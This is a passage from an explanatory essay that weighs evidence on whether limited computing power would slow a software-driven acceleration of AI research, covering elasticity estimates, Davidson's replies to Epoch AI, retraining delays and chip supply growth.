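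The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that the estimate near zero "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed. The estimate that OpenAI spent 90 percent on experiments that year suggests a very different split, perhaps because the two sources define training differently. The other estimate is also fragile. Calculating compute prices differently lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, though the lower estimate is too imprecise to rule out 1.

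In a later paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The main unknown is whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. Chan and colleagues point out that small experiments may reveal little about what works at a much larger scale, but that researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models.

The best test would be for AI companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

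Asking managers how much faster research would go with twice the staff might not be enough to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If the two inputs start with equal weight, doubling the staff makes research 1.38 times as fast at σ = 0.7, 1.41 times at σ = 1 and 1.47 times at σ = 2.58, and no manager could guess precisely enough to tell these apart. With ten times the staff, the figures are 2.4, 3.2 and 4.6, which are easier to distinguish. Answers about doubling could still identify a σ near zero, because twice the staff would then add almost nothing.

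### Epoch AI's argument and Davidson's reply

Without good data on AI research, one can look at other industries. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Epoch AI argues that if AI research is similar, an acceleration based on software alone would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. Of the software fields Epoch AI compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each at three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how well labour could replace them.

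Epoch AI's other evidence was that programming tools had already automated much of researchers' work without a dramatic acceleration. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic weakens that argument.

An earlier post, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, has better data on one program, the chess engine Stockfish. Its developers test each proposed change, so the number of tests measures research effort. The estimated return on this effort is 0.83 (standard error 0.15), which is below the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration but too close to rule it out.

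Tom Davidson replied to Epoch AI in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculated the maximum speed of research if labour became unlimited and computing power stayed the same. For σ below 1,

maximum speed = (weight of compute)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

The last column of the table gives his results with equal weights for labour and compute. The other columns give the same model's results for smaller increases in labour.

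| σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.67 | 2.3× | 3.8× | 4× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 0.91 | 3.0× | 18× | 1,024× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | No limit |

If σ is 0.7, the value for manufacturing, the maximum is about five. Davidson finds a maximum below ten implausible because unlimited numbers of brilliant AI researchers could improve every part of the process and choose far better experiments. He thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited computing power would do little to slow the early part of a takeoff but could matter a great deal later. His estimate is a judgement based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could accept a low maximum instead.

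Davidson's criticism of the manufacturing figure is stronger. In studies of σ, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, while a takeoff would change it by many factors of ten. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, possibly because firms need time to reorganise around whatever has become abundant. Factories take years to do this, but Davidson thinks AI researchers might need only days or weeks.

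Davidson also objects to treating computing power as a fixed number of experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This would not help if experiments had to keep up with the largest models, since a company would use the same efficiency gains to make those models better. But Davidson argues that this version of the bottleneck argument "proves too much". Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the number of large experiments that anyone could run has fallen over ten years. Progress did not slow, as it should have if those experiments were the bottleneck.

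This is good evidence against a σ of almost zero. OpenAI and Anthropic also increased their staff two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024, which would have made little sense if extra researchers were useless without more large experiments. The hiring is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.5 or 0.7, at which extra staff still help.

Davidson put the chance of a large software-only acceleration at 10 to 40 percent. He defined this as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. Effective training compute counts better algorithms as well as chips.

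### What a low σ implies about the past

Labour and compute enter the model in the same way, so a low σ also limits what more chips can achieve when researchers are scarce. This can be tested against history. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or at least a millionfold in ten years. Suppose a company's research compute grew a millionfold while its research staff grew a thousandfold, and the two began with equal weight. At σ = 0.7, researchers would now be the bottleneck, and ten times more compute would make research only 8 percent faster.

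The Gemini researcher guessed a fivefold speedup, not 8 percent. If σ were 0.7, compute's share of spending should also have fallen as compute became cheaper, but the share rose. Either σ is higher than 0.7 or raw computing power is the wrong measure.

The objection is much weaker if experiments have to grow with the largest models. The number of large experiments did not grow a millionfold, so researchers had no surplus of them, and companies had to spend more on computing power just to keep the number steady. The history is therefore strong evidence against a low σ for raw computing power, but it is consistent with a moderately low σ for large experiments.

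### Waiting for training runs

A company with plenty of chips may still have to wait for its next model, because training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. The AI 2027 forecast allows about 0.3 years (3.6 months) for each of the first two steps after coding is automated, which is barely enough time for one such run.

Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) estimates the delay from retraining. In its spreadsheet model, retraining makes a software-only takeoff about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Unless the other assumptions are extreme, the takeoff lasts more than ten months with the 100-day run and more than seven months with the 30-day run.

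Developers can shorten the wait by giving up some improvement in the model. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, a training run that took 90 days can produce an equally good model in nine, or a better one in 90. A company in a hurry would probably choose something in between, and its runs would get shorter as its algorithms improved. It could also keep improving a finished model with further training or better tools instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows how far either method can go.

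### Whether computing power stays fixed

Researchers who ask whether software progress could sustain itself hold computing power fixed to measure the feedback from better algorithms alone. Using their answer to forecast AI progress repeats the fixed-input assumption, with computing power held fixed instead of human labor.

The amount of work a given chip can do is already changing quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, and the figure measures the cost of using models, not of testing ideas. Even so, a forecaster who assumed that the cost of experiments would stay fixed could be wrong by a large factor within two years. Even if experiments must grow with the largest models, a company could still keep its largest model the same size for a while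 and spend the savings on research.

The number of chips is also growing, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year. If ten times as much computing power makes research five times as fast, a year of this growth would make research 2.3 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Three months of growth would make it only 1.2 times as fast. Holding chips fixed is therefore a reasonable approximation for a takeoff that lasts a few months but a poor one for a takeoff of several years.

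Better AI can also help pay for chips. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although outside investors still finance most of their spending. But companies can buy computing power only as fast as others can supply it. Chan and colleagues say that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years, whereas a company can use a better algorithm almost at once. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects computing power to keep growing exponentially until 2030 but lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might not.

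AI could speed up the design of chips, power stations and the factories that make their parts, but people or robots would still have to build them. If a shortage of chips limits AI research, the next human bottleneck may be construction workers and electricians.
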